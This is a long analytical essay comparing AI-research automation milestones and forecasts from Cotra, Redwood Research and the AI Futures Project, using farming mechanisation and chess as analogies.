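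The result also depends on the agents' computing budget. Dismissing the staff saves their salaries, and the definition leaves open whether the company may spend that money on more agents. In Jones's model it would, because the total budget is fixed. Suppose extra computing power let the AI in the ten-stage project work twice as fast at every stage once the people had gone. It would then pass the 25% test at *m* = 4.2, about eight months sooner. In practice extra computing power might help less, because agents have not been good at using it. When Redwood Research set agents to improve something that was already well optimised, the agents mostly tried small tweaks and spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week.

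A company whose staff left tomorrow would also need to reorganise, because its tools and division of labour suit people. Agents might do much better with a few months to rebuild them. Cotra describes how AI managers could divide a large project into pieces for AI workers, with all of them keeping records so thorough that no agent has to understand the whole. If large projects are mostly bundles of smaller ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. Still, a test that allows time to reorganise is easier to pass than one that measures output as soon as the staff leave.

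The length of the test can make the milestone date earlier or later. In the first few weeks, agents could rely on plans and half-finished experiments left by the human researchers, so a short test would overstate their ability. Over two years they would run out of inherited plans, but they would also have time to improve themselves, so AI that was 60% slower than the full team at the beginning might be hardly slower at the end.

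Cotra's test removes the technical staff but doesn't mention executives or product managers, and the January description of the milestone still has human researchers setting goals. One remaining manager with good judgement could be enough to pass the test. In the ten-stage project, a manager who can do the tenth stage in a week eliminates the slowdown, even if AI can't do that stage at all. Redwood Research avoids much of this problem by removing everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research. Its own experience suggests that small amounts of human help matter. Agents on long software projects made mistakes that were obvious to a person who barely knew the project, and Redwood expects large returns from 15 minutes of human advice a day.

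The January test also removes people from only one company. Researchers elsewhere would keep publishing, and the agents could copy their ideas. In April, Cotra wrote about removing people from a whole sector, which is a harder test, especially if AI lacks new ideas.

No leading company has a reason to run any version of this experiment. A company just short of the 25% threshold would lose more than a quarter of its pace while competing with rivals. Anyone judging whether the milestone has arrived will have to estimate the result from smaller trials, such as research projects that agents carry out alone.

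### What Cotra forecasts

In her January Planned Obsolescence forecasts, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would reach the 25% milestone by the end of 2026. She gave 5% to TED-AI, which beats the top human experts at virtually everything. The main path she saw to TED-AI was that AI R&D would be automated in the middle of the year and AI would then improve very rapidly. If TED-AI can only arrive after AI R&D is automated, the two figures imply that it would follow before the end of the year in half of the cases where that happens. She also gave 2.5% to self-sufficient AI and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control.

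By March, Cotra thought the January forecasts for software had been much too conservative. The median forecast had been a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that by February. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by year's end. Yet in April Cotra still thought AI research was probably short of adequacy, so the ability to complete longer software tasks evidently did not establish whether agents could run the research by themselves.

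In the April post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra puts research adequacy within the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. At parity, AI would do the work of millions of researchers instead of today's thousands, so Cotra expects supremacy within another year. Redwood Research gives Cotra's median for research parity as early 2030, which is consistent with the post's estimate, and the median for AI production parity as mid 2032.

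Counting from April 2026, adequacy was about two years away, parity about four, and supremacy at most about five. Choosing parity instead of adequacy doubles the wait, and choosing supremacy multiplies it by up to two and a half. This supports Cotra's claim that changing the definition can "double or triple" a short forecast. The ratio could be larger, since Cotra would not have been completely shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

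But the claim doesn't fit Cotra's introductory example, the 25% threshold. That threshold lies between parity and supremacy, and Cotra expects AI to go from one to the other in a year or less. Choosing a different threshold in that range would therefore change a four-year wait by a quarter at most. In the ten-stage project, *m* would have to halve about every four months, instead of every six, to get from parity to no slowdown in a year.

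Redwood Research's forecasts also suggest that the exact percentage matters little. They give a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028, and about 26% for a much stricter milestone, at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. The median for parity is early 2031, so its probability rises by 20 points in a little over two years. At that rate, the four-point gap between the milestones is equivalent to about five months. The ten-stage project takes 18 months to get from parity to the 5% milestone, so the forecasts imply faster progress by then.

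Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can also exaggerate the wait between them. Redwood Research's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but its median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. This happens when a wait is usually short but has some chance of being very long. Suppose AI must pass two milestones in turn, and each step independently takes 1 year with 60% probability and 10 years with 40%. The median wait for each step is 1 year, but the chance that both are quick is only 36%, so the median date for the second milestone is 11 years away. The two medians are 10 years apart, although the second step will most likely take 1 year.

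Cotra would probably give earlier dates today. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Cotra called the finding the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra wrote that the finding, taken naively, implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, with superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

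The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is also a removal test. A company that would rather have its AI than the world's best researchers would presumably also choose its AI over its own staff, so this milestone should come no earlier than parity. Until November, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance before 2029. The project has moved its dates, and Lifland and colleagues now give 2027, at least two years before Cotra's April median for parity, the easier milestone. The definitions would push the dates the other way, so they can't explain the difference. Some of it must come from the seven months of news between the two forecasts.

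## Farming and chess without people

In the April post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that in every major sector of the economy, the loss of output from removing the people "is and has always been 100%", which is why Cotra's scale starts there. For example, farmers have far more machines than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and people would starve, just as they would have then.

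The usual statistics make farming look almost fully automated. Farming's share of the US workforce fell from 72% in 1820 to 38% in 1900 and 2.4% in 2000, according to Olmstead's *Agriculture* (2006), a chapter of a standard collection of American historical statistics. Farms provided 2.6 million jobs in 2022, or 1.2% of US employment, according to Kassel's *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (2023).

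Labour hours per unit of output fell even further. The table shows the hours of work needed to produce 100 bushels of American wheat. One column gives national averages from *Labor Used to Produce Field Crops* (1964), a bulletin of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Economic Research Service. The other is for a farm using a particular set of machines, such as a 1930 tractor with a three-bottom plough and a 12-foot combine. Its figures come from Bellis's *History of American Agriculture* and, up to 1930, match the hours per acre in Olmstead's chronology.

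| Period | National average | Farm with a particular set of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1800s | 373 (about 1800) | 250–300 (1830s) |
| End of the 1800s | 108 (about 1900) | 40–50 (1890) |
| Early 1930s | 70 (1930–34) | 15–20 (1930) |
| Late 1950s | 17 (1955–59) | 6–12 (1955) |
| 1960s | 12 (1960–63) | 5 (1965) |
| 1980s | not in the bulletin | 3 (1987) |

The averages fell by 97% in about 160 years, and the other series fell by 99%. Joining the two to compare 373 hours with 3 would be a mistake, because in the early 1930s a well-equipped farm needed only about a quarter of the labour of an average one.

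Neither series is very exact. The USDA estimated hours mainly from assumed labour requirements per acre, not from surveys, according to *Measuring Agricultural Labor Hours and the Rate of Return to Equity* (1986). But a thirtyfold fall is much too large to be an artifact of the method.

### Labour saved and output without labour

The figure of "99% of the labour saved" measures what would happen if the machines went away, so it does not mean that farming is 99% of the way to running without people.

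Suppose 100 bushels used to take *h*₀ hours of work and now take *h*. If the same people went back to the old methods, their output would fall by

1 − *h*/*h*₀

which is the share of labour saved. It is therefore an estimate of the machine-removal slowdown, assuming the number of farm workers stays the same. With *h* at 3 and *h*₀ at 275, the slowdown is 99%, in line with Cotra's guess that giving up farm machinery would cut yields by well over 90%.

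Some of that loss has nothing to do with machines. Between about 1800 and 1960–63, wheat yields rose from 15 bushels an acre to 25, partly because of fertiliser and better varieties, which farmers would still have without machines. Hours per *acre* fell 95%, from 56 to 2.9, which is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of machines alone.

Two billion bushels of wheat, roughly what the United States harvests in a year, would take about 5.5 billion hours of work with the methods of the 1830s, but 60 million with the machines of 1987. For comparison, Durost and Black's *Changes in Farm Production and Efficiency, 1977* puts all the work on American farms in 1977, livestock included, at 4.7 billion hours.

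The human-removal slowdown depends on how well the machines would do the remaining work by themselves, which these statistics don't measure. In 1987 the remaining three hours included driving the tractor and the combine. Without drivers, the machines wouldn't plant or harvest any wheat, so the output would be zero and the slowdown 100%, as in 1830.

A forecaster also cannot find the date of adequacy by extrapolating labour hours, because hours that keep halving never reach zero. Between the 1830s and 1987, hours per 100 bushels halved about every 24 years. Another century at that pace would cut three hours to about ten minutes, and those ten minutes might still be essential.

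The last few farm workers don't seem to be disappearing, either. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Employment in U.S. agriculture grew 10 percent between 2010 and 2024* reports that hired farm employment in the United States stopped falling in the 2000s and then rose by 10% between 2010 and 2024, from 1.07 million to 1.18 million jobs. Some crops have also been slow to mechanize. Hours of labor per acre of tobacco rose from 356 to 488 between 1910–14 and 1960–63, while hours per acre of wheat fell by four fifths.

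### The Hands Free Hectare

One experiment came close to testing Cotra's claim. In October 2016, engineers at Harper Adams University in England and the company Precision Decisions set out to grow a hectare of cereal with no operators on the machines and no agronomists in the field. They bought ordinary farm vehicles and fitted them with a drone autopilot running open-source software (Harper Adams University, *The Hands Free Hectare project*, 2019).

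Autonomous machines sowed, sprayed and harvested a crop of spring barley in 2017. Because nobody could enter the fenced field, a drone took samples. The combine took about five hours to harvest the one hectare, partly because of rain, according to Farmers Weekly's *Autonomous machine harvests first robot-grown crop* (2017). The tractor left missed strips where it had not driven quite straight.

UKRI's *‘Hands-free’ crop harvested by robots in world-first trial* reports a yield of 4.5 tonnes, against a prediction of 5, and a total project cost of less than £200,000. The 10% shortfall is weak evidence that removing people from the field reduced output, because the comparison is with a forecast and not with a neighbouring plot farmed in the usual way. The team's own agronomist had predicted 4.5 tonnes.

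More importantly, people stayed out of the field, but the harvest still depended on their work throughout the season. They chose the crop, wrote the software, planned the routes and decided when to spray. They also worked around the machines' limits. For example, the team ran out of time to adapt the tractor to drive alongside the combine, so it kept the two well apart to avoid a collision, as a team member explains in Harper Adams University's *Harvest completed at world-first project to farm a crop exclusively with robots*.

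The trial does show that driving, the largest part of the remaining labour on a grain farm, no longer needs a person on board. A later study by four Harper Adams academics drew on the university's follow-up project, the Hands Free Farm. It concluded that autonomous equipment was technically and economically feasible for arable crops and could let medium-sized farms produce at close to the minimum cost per unit. Even so, CPM Magazine's *Autonomous ambitions* (2021) lists cost and the machines' actual capabilities among the hurdles people usually blame for slow adoption.

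Commercial machines divide the work in the same way. In January 2025 the tractor maker John Deere showed its second-generation autonomy kit, which uses 16 cameras to let a large tractor till a field with no one in the cab. A farmer still brings the tractor to the field, sets it up and starts it from a phone. Deere aims to automate the whole season by 2030, but only for maize and soybeans.

### What the percentage depends on

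Machines that can run for a while without people are easy to find outside the big sectors. Milking robots have been on sale since the 1990s. A cow walks into the stall when it likes, and the robot cleans the teats, attaches the cups and removes them. If the farmer disappeared, milking would continue until the milk tank was full or the feed ran out, which would happen within a few days. In Japan, the robot maker Fanuc has a factory where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time with nobody on the floor.

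So what is the human-removal slowdown for a milking robot? It depends on the period. If machines run normally for *u* days and then stop, the loss of output over a longer period of *T* days is 1 − *u*/*T*. Assuming two days for the milking robots and thirty for the factory:

| | Loss over a week | Loss over a year | Loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking robots | 71% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
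| Robot factory | 0% | 92% | 99.2% |

The loss approaches 100% but never reaches it. Taken literally, Cotra's definition of adequacy (a slowdown below 100%) would therefore include any machine that runs for an hour after its operator leaves. Cotra evidently means production that continues after the stocks and plans people left behind have run out. A definition could make this explicit by measuring the rate of output at the end of the period instead of the total. By that measure, the milking robots and the factory both have a slowdown of 100%.

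Where the sector's boundary is drawn matters at least as much. The Hands Free Hectare suggests that arable farming might lose little if people left only the fields. If they also left the farmyard, nobody would refill the seed drill or clear a blocked combine. The USDA's wheat figures exclude this kind of work, including machinery repairs, fence mending, business trips and record-keeping. In 1977, overhead and miscellaneous jobs took 0.7 billion of the 4.7 billion hours of farm labour.

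Farms also depend on people who make diesel, fertiliser and spare parts. Official statistics that look beyond the farm mostly count a different group. Kassel's figure of 10.4% of US employment, for agriculture and related industries, mostly adds people who process, sell and serve food, and tractors could run without them. If the definition covered everything a tractor needs, it would soon include most of heavy industry, and the question would become whether machines can sustain themselves without people.

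Finally, the milestone's definition should specify whether people may prepare in advance. Cotra imagines people magically prevented from farming, apparently without notice. Nearly all the world's tractors would then be useless, because they need a driver. With two years' warning, engineers could fit many of them with autopilots, as the Harper Adams team did with common models on a small budget, and build automatic stations for fuel and seed. Machines could then plausibly bring in a grain harvest or two before breakdowns stopped them, though they would pick very few strawberries.

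Cotra's claim therefore holds for whole sectors, over years, without preparation, but is weaker for narrow activities over short periods. This matters for AI research because an AI company is narrower than a sector, and its agents depend on data centres rather than diesel. People would presumably keep those data centres running during Cotra's test, so the fair comparison is with a farm whose suppliers and mechanics are still working. Under those conditions, grain farming is much closer to adequacy than the image of idle combines suggests.

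### Chess passes every stage

Cotra illustrates supremacy with chess. If you wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar, computers playing alone would easily beat teams of people and computers. A person on such a team can still draw by deferring to the computer on every move, but is then "pure deadweight".

Adequacy in chess means playing a complete game without help, however badly. The usual date for this milestone is 1957, when Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM wrote a program that played full chess on an IBM 704, taking about eight minutes a move. Alan Turing had devised a chess program earlier, but he had to work out its moves by hand, so it hardly counts as playing without help.

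In chess either partner can play alone, so parity comes when the computer becomes the stronger player. The date depends on which human the computer is compared with. A program called Mac Hack was beating amateurs in tournaments by 1967. Parity with the best player in the world came in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. That was a narrow win by a purpose-built machine that had lost to Kasparov the year before. A more cautious date is 2006, when Deep Fritz, a program for ordinary computers, beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

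Human-computer teams began competing soon after Deep Blue's win. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first well-known match of this kind in León, Spain, in 1998, each with a computer at the board. From 2005 to 2008, a group in Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use any computer help they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first tournament. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines (chess-playing programs), evidently because skill at working with the engines mattered more than skill at chess.

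The human partner's main job was to decide which program to trust when several gave conflicting advice, rather than find better moves, according to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. People could also learn which openings an opposing engine had stored and prepare a trap, according to an earlier post, *What are humans still good for?* (2013).

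It is harder to say when this help stopped being useful. The best data are in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves that freestyle teams and engines playing alone made between 2005 and 2008. The study covered about 850 performances of each kind, each with at least 100 moves.

The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error per move was slightly higher than the engines'.

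The teams were at a disadvantage because the engines' best results on error came from matches with much more thinking time. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. But agreeing with Stockfish is not the same as playing well, and a team that consults several engines may drift towards the moves that most engines choose. The results are consistent with human partners still helping a little in those years, or at least doing no harm.

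By 2013, some commentators cited in the earlier Marginal Revolution post thought people no longer added anything at 90 minutes a game. With so little time, people's attempts to improve on the engine's moves might have no consistent benefit or even make the play worse. If a person overrules the engine on close calls and is right less than half the time, the team would do better on average if the person never overruled it. A sensible partner would learn to stop, and would then contribute nothing while still taking time and money. That is enough for the engine to have supremacy on Cotra's per-dollar measure.

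| Stage | Date | Years since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: first program to play a full game | 1957 | |
| Parity with the world champion | 1997 (or 2006) | 40 (or 49) |
| Supremacy at about 90 minutes a game | roughly 2008–2013 | 11–16 (or 2–7) |

The last date is based more on opinion than on measurement. Still, chess took decades to go from adequacy to parity, and much less time to go from parity to supremacy. That fits Cotra's expectation that the second step will also be shorter in AI research, but it gives no reason to expect either step to take only a year or two.

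### How far apart the thresholds are in chess

Chess ratings allow a rough estimate of the slowdown itself. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Treat the score as output, and let a human-computer team play an opponent of its own strength, so that it scores 0.5. Now remove the person. If the engine alone is 920 points weaker than the team, the score falls by 99%. At 191 points weaker it falls by 50%, at 89 points by 25% and at 35 points by 10%.

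An engine that improved steadily would therefore spend most of its time above 50% and pass the last few thresholds in quick succession. As with Cotra's test for AI research, moving the threshold from 25% to 10% would change the date much less than moving it from 99% to 50%.

In the ten-stage research project, losing either side at parity cut output by 81%. The loss can be much smaller in chess. If a person and an engine are equally strong and play 100 points better together, losing either one lowers the score by only 28%, because each can play the whole game, whereas the AI in the research project was very slow at one essential stage. The loss at parity depends on how much the two sides need each other, so parity is a poor guide to how well machines would manage alone.

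Comparing farming with modern chess shows that we can infer almost nothing about how much machines depend on people from how much people depend on machines. The top chess engines have ratings above 3,500, and the best people about 2,850. These ratings come from separate pools of players, so the 650-point gap is only indicative, but it implies that a team would lose about 95% of its score without its engine. The machine-removal slowdown is therefore about as large in chess as in wheat farming. Removing the people, however, would not lower the team's score in chess, but it would stop all production in farming.

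### Correspondence chess as a check

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and the main international federation allows engines. If a human partner can still help anywhere, it should be here, where there is time to compare engines and explore lines that the engines drop too early.

People stayed useful for longer in this form of the game. The commentators who had concluded in 2013 that people no longer helped in 90-minute games thought they still helped at a day per move. In February 2016, Tim cited an article about the correspondence player Leonardo Ljubicic in a mailing-list post and concluded that humans still had something to add. So supremacy in slow chess, if it has come at all, came at least three years later than in fast chess and at least 19 years after Deep Blue.

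Nobody seems to have a firm date for the end of this period, partly because game results no longer show whether the person is helping. Most games in top correspondence events are now draws. When both sides play almost perfectly, a player who improves on the engine's moves scores the same half point as one who copies them. The human-removal slowdown falls to zero but never becomes negative, and the only thing left to count is the person's time.

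According to the 2024 Marginal Revolution post, chess engines became so strong that the human partner's old job of choosing between them no longer made sense. The choice mattered again for a while after engines built on quite different principles appeared, but this time a program made it.

Research projects last months, so they are closer in length to correspondence chess than to a 90-minute game. A laboratory might find that people add nothing to a task done in an afternoon but are still worth consulting about the direction of a long project. A week-long removal test could easily miss this.

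### Why research may not follow chess

The rules of chess never change, and an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each immediately. Only the easily checked part of AI research is like that. Researchers also have to decide which question to ask, a choice that chess engines never have to make.

Chess also requires only a computer and electricity, so a better program improves play immediately. AI research can run short of computing power however clever the researchers are, and getting more means waiting for new chips and data centers. These differences suggest that the later stages could take longer in research than in chess.

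The feedback loop in AI R&D is a reason to expect a shorter gap between parity and supremacy than in chess. Chess has no such loop, since an engine that beats the world champion doesn't help anyone write a better engine. The 11 to 16 years chess took to go from parity to supremacy therefore can't count as evidence against the single year Cotra allows for AI research.

Chess has the same boundary problem as farming. "Behind every engine is a team of programmers, engineers, and chess experts," as The New Atlantis put it in 2019. AlphaZero, which learned in 2017 by playing against itself from only the rules, still needed engineers but not chess experts. If everyone working on chess engines had quit in 1997, the engines would have kept playing at the same level indefinitely, because people were not needed for the play, which is the output in chess. The output of AI R&D is improvement, so Cotra's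 test removes the people who improve the systems, whom the chess example leaves in place.

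## Automated Coder: choosing AI over human programmers

The Automated Coder (AC) milestone is parity as Cotra defines it, but only in the programming that AI research requires. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the milestone, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the programmers in the comparison work without AI and lose no time relearning how to do so. A real company would lose some time, so this assumption makes the milestone a little harder to reach. Lifland expects programmers to remain useful even after AI reaches it. But by the time AI can replace a programmer completely, it will probably be much better than people at most programming tasks, and so will already have made programmers many times faster.

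Lifland counts building experiments and infrastructure as coding, but treats choosing experiments, interpreting them and setting research direction as a separate skill, research taste. A company with an Automated Coder could therefore still depend heavily on people. Lifland recalled that in the AI Futures Model, which the group uses for its forecasts, even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast. Research taste and computing power would limit further gains.

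The scenario *AI 2027* used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as an AI system that a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run as 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The Automated Coder only has to be worth more than the company's existing programmers working at their normal speed. Neither milestone requires research taste, although the scenario's *Timelines Forecast* estimates that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much of it as a typical researcher at a leading AI company.

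Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is far broader than either, since it covers virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader asked whether that included matching an expert mechanical engineer at designing a machine with hundreds of components, and the forecasters said it did.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than the superhuman coder it replaced, but put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the delay came from correcting a mistake that Lifland explained to AXRP. The old model assumed that if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. But improvements get harder to find, and some of the extra productivity only makes up for that.

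### The time-horizon method

The AI Futures Model can forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive in three ways, based on time horizon, coding uplift or company revenue. Each method estimates the effective compute the milestone needs, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data. The rest of the model estimates when a leading company will have that much.

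The time-horizon method requires choosing the length of task at which AI could replace programmers, and people disagree widely about it. Kokotajlo's figure was three years of human work at 80% reliability until spring 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to cut it to one year. Lifland's was about 125 years. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog thought one month might be enough.

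How much this matters depends on whether the doublings get shorter. The table assumes a 2,000-hour working year and a starting 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, METR's May 2026 figure for Mythos Preview. It gives the wait in months for two cases. In the first, every doubling takes four months, which was Kokotajlo's spring estimate. In the second, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland recalled using a similar rate in the original *AI 2027* model.

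| Required time horizon | Steady doublings | Shortening doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 23 | 18 |
| 1 year | 37 | 25 |
| 3 years | 44 | 27 |
| 125 years | 65 | 33 |
| No finite length is enough | never | 40 |

Kokotajlo's cut in the requirement from three years to one removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. That brings the date forward by six months if doublings are steady and by two if they shorten. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 adds 28 months with steady doublings and eight with shortening ones. Under Lifland's 125-year requirement, the choice of trend moves the date by more than two and a half years.

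Lifland gives a 90% chance that each doubling of AI's time horizon will take less time than the last. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks takes many separate skills, but an AI that can manage a 100-year project already has most of the skills needed for a 500-year project, such as making plans and noticing mistakes. Lifland also expects AI to become better than the best person at tasks of every length. Its success rate would then be at least 50% at every length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which steady exponential growth would never reach.

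The physicist found this unconvincing because a whole career contains perhaps ten years of actual programming, so an AI with a finite time horizon could surpass every programmer. The horizon could then keep doubling at the old rate, much as chess engines kept improving after they surpassed people. Past data can do little to settle this disagreement, because Lifland's belief that doubling times will shorten barely depends on them. Lifland conceded on AXRP that such forecasts will rest on people's intuitions until forecasters find a trend and agree on how to extrapolate it.

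Forecasts from this method also show that the assumed pace of progress can move a date more than the requirement does. In the spring, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement and also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Three years of work was then about 12 doublings away from the longest 80% time horizon, 1.5 hours. If the doubling time stays constant, the shorter estimate brings the date forward by 18 months and the lower requirement by only 6. The update lists no change in Lifland's requirement, yet Lifland's date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's.

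### The uplift method

By August the group preferred to forecast coding uplift. The simple version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI contributes, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today and 20x at the milestone, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. These give the 21-month wait calculated earlier, which ends in May 2028.

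With a 20x uplift, coding that used to take 100 hours takes 5. The threshold is this high because AI's abilities are assumed to be uneven. While AI is still too bad at one part of programming to replace people, it can make the other parts almost instant. The threshold depends on this assumption. In the ten-stage project described earlier, parity came when people and AI together were only 5.3 times as fast as people alone. Using 5.3x as the threshold would halve Kokotajlo's wait, to about 10 months.

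The full model removes the need to choose this number. It represents coding as many tasks of different difficulty and uses today's uplift and its growth rate to estimate the level of capability at which AI could do all of them alone. Uplift minus 1 grows almost exponentially when AI is far from the milestone, and its doubling time shortens as AI gets closer.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much harder the superhuman coder is to achieve. If we count only the speed of its agents, it corresponds to an uplift of 30x, which would come about three months after 20x. If we also count the 30-fold increase in the number of agents, it corresponds to 900x, which would take another 25 months. The true gap is probably somewhere in between, because extra programmers have to coordinate and so help less than faster ones. Lifland calls the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger", which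 suggests the gap is nearer the lower end of that range.

### How much AI speeds up programmers now

The starting point causes more trouble than the threshold. METR found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x in a study of developers, but thought the figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The problem got worse, and Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said METR could no longer really measure uplift because nobody wanted to give up their AI.

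In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them 4x as productive on average (a geometric mean), which the forecasters think is probably an overestimate. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts Redwood Research published, privately estimated 1.7x for all AI R&D labour. The figure for coding alone should be higher, since AI helps more with coding than with most other research work.

This table gives the number of months until uplift reaches 20x from each of these starting points:

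| Present uplift | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (METR, low end) | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2x (METR, high end) | 33 | 23 |
| 1.7x (Greenblatt, all AI R&D labour) | 24 | 17 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 21 | 15 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff) | 13 | 9 |

The waits range from 9 to 44 months for the same milestone and threshold. Raising the threshold from 20x to the full model's 32x adds only three and a half months in the five-month column and two and a half in the other.

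The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Staff estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings of the part above 1x, or one every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the newest model, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, the surveys could give the correct growth rate even though they overstate today's uplift. Kokotajlo chose five months instead, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both felt that growth was slower.

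### Revenue and other checks

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and in August the forecasters estimated that the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They extend the relationship between revenue and ECI and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

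They expect revenue growth to slow soon to between 5x and 7x a year. At that pace, doubling the required revenue delays the milestone by four or five months, and raising it tenfold delays it by 14 to 17 months. Revenue is easy to count but measures coding ability only indirectly. A company could earn more by raising its profit margins or by giving customers computing power it would otherwise use for research.

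Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, although he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. This is some reassurance, but the methods are hardly independent, because one person chose all the inputs and the same model turned each set into a date. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. If progress continued at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. However, these averages include measures such as benchmark scores and spending. Uplift, the measure closest to the milestone, was much further behind, partly because the forecasters had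 since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

These were their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other, but the late ones are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output. Halstead thought the model's probabilities, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were overconfident and lowered both by about ten points. Lifland moved the date later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and good training data might run short. Lifland had been similarly cautious in forecasting the superhuman coder for 2030 when *AI 2027*'s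 model gave December 2028, and in August the later date seemed closer to the truth.

### From coding to everything else

Widening the domain moves the date much more than raising the level does. Kokotajlo's spring medians were mid 2028 for the Automated Coder and about July 2029 for TED-AI, roughly a year apart. Lifland's medians at the beginning of 2026 were early 2032 and January 2035, almost three years apart. Of the changes in level considered above, only an extreme one, such as requiring a time horizon of 125 years instead of one year, moves the date as much, and only if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate.

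Greenblatt forecasts a milestone within this interval, parity across all of AI R&D. Redwood Research gives his median for it as early 2031, and his chart shows the Automated Coder as more likely than research parity in every year. The Automated Coder is easier because AI can reach it while still depending on people for research taste. In a comment that spring, Greenblatt put the Automated Coder a little earlier than Lifland's date of mid 2030, at least half a year before research parity. His median for TED-AI is in the second half of 2034, so most of the interval falls after research parity.

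Greenblatt's definition of TED-AI may also be harder to meet than the AI Futures Project's. He worries that the project's detailed criteria are weaker than it intended, and he adds a requirement that AI beat human experts at remote work in any reasonably important R&D field.

In early 2026 he also roughly doubled his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. He did so mainly because several models had exceeded his expectations and agents had completed software projects that would take humans months.

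### The November forecasts

In November, Lifland and colleagues shifted their focus from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they all expected in 2027. An AI that a company prefers to the world's best researchers must also be able to do their coding, so the Automated Coder should arrive no later. This implies that Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder moved about two years or more earlier in under three months, though its definition did not change.

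The reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, from which they calculated that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. A 1.7x speedup in overall progress is a much bigger effect than the 1.7x labour uplift Greenblatt had estimated. In the simple model from Cotra's test, where progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, a 1.7x pace would require about 2.9 times as much labour.

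Different methods still gave different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When the forecasters kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7x figure, the median was February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending the uplift reported by staff gave mid 2028. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not establish why the August model had been wrong.

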